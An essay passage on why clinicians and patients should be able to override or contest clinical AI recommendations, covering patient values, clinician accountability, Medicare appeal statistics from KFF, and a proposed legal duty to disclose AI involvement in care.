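Some arguments for override don't depend on people catching an AI's mistakes. Parsons and Rodman base part of their case in *Annals of Internal Medicine* (October 2026) on how doctors and patients choose treatments. According to UVA Research News, choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and there is no single correct answer. Trials often exclude people with several illnesses or unusual circumstances, and patients may want something other than what the trial measured.

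Suppose an AI recommends an operation for an 84-year-old man because it gives him his best chance of living another five years. He turns it down because his wife has dementia and he doesn't want to spend weeks away from her. The doctor should override the recommendation, even though the AI calculated his chances correctly. A hospital that judged overrides only by survival would count this one as needless.

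An AI could ask the man about his wife and change its recommendation, so respecting his values doesn't strictly require a doctor. But somebody must be able to reject the AI's first answer, and the patient has the best claim to do so.

Parsons and Rodman also give a practical reason for keeping clinicians accountable. They believe a clinician who will be held responsible, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options more carefully than a system that faces no consequences. This may be true, but the jury experiments suggest that facing consequences can also distort a doctor's judgement. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit may order a scan for self-protection.

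They also hold that clinicians own a decision only if they have thought it through themselves and stand to lose something if it goes badly. Many workplaces don't meet that condition. A doctor who signs 50 denials in a few seconds hasn't reasoned about any of them, and holding that doctor accountable would produce the arrangement Elish describes. The accountability argument therefore supports override only where people have the time and authority to override.

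A right to contest decisions lets patients challenge an AI's decision even when their doctor agrees with it, so it covers cases that doctors' overrides don't. But few people use it. According to KFF, a US health policy organisation, private Medicare plans fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of those denials, and the plans at least partly reversed 81.7% of the denials they reconsidered. So appeals changed just under 10% of all denials. Nobody knows how many of the remaining denials were wrong. These figures include denials that didn't involve an algorithm.

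People also can't contest an AI's part in a decision if they don't know it had one. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that US doctors should have to tell patients when an AI has played a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. Courts already treat a change of surgeon or a trainee's involvement as relevant to consent. Under the proposed rule, the woman whom the model left off the review list would learn that software had helped decide who was seen first, and she could then ask a doctor to look again. The rule wouldn't let patients veto the AI or insist on a human-only process.
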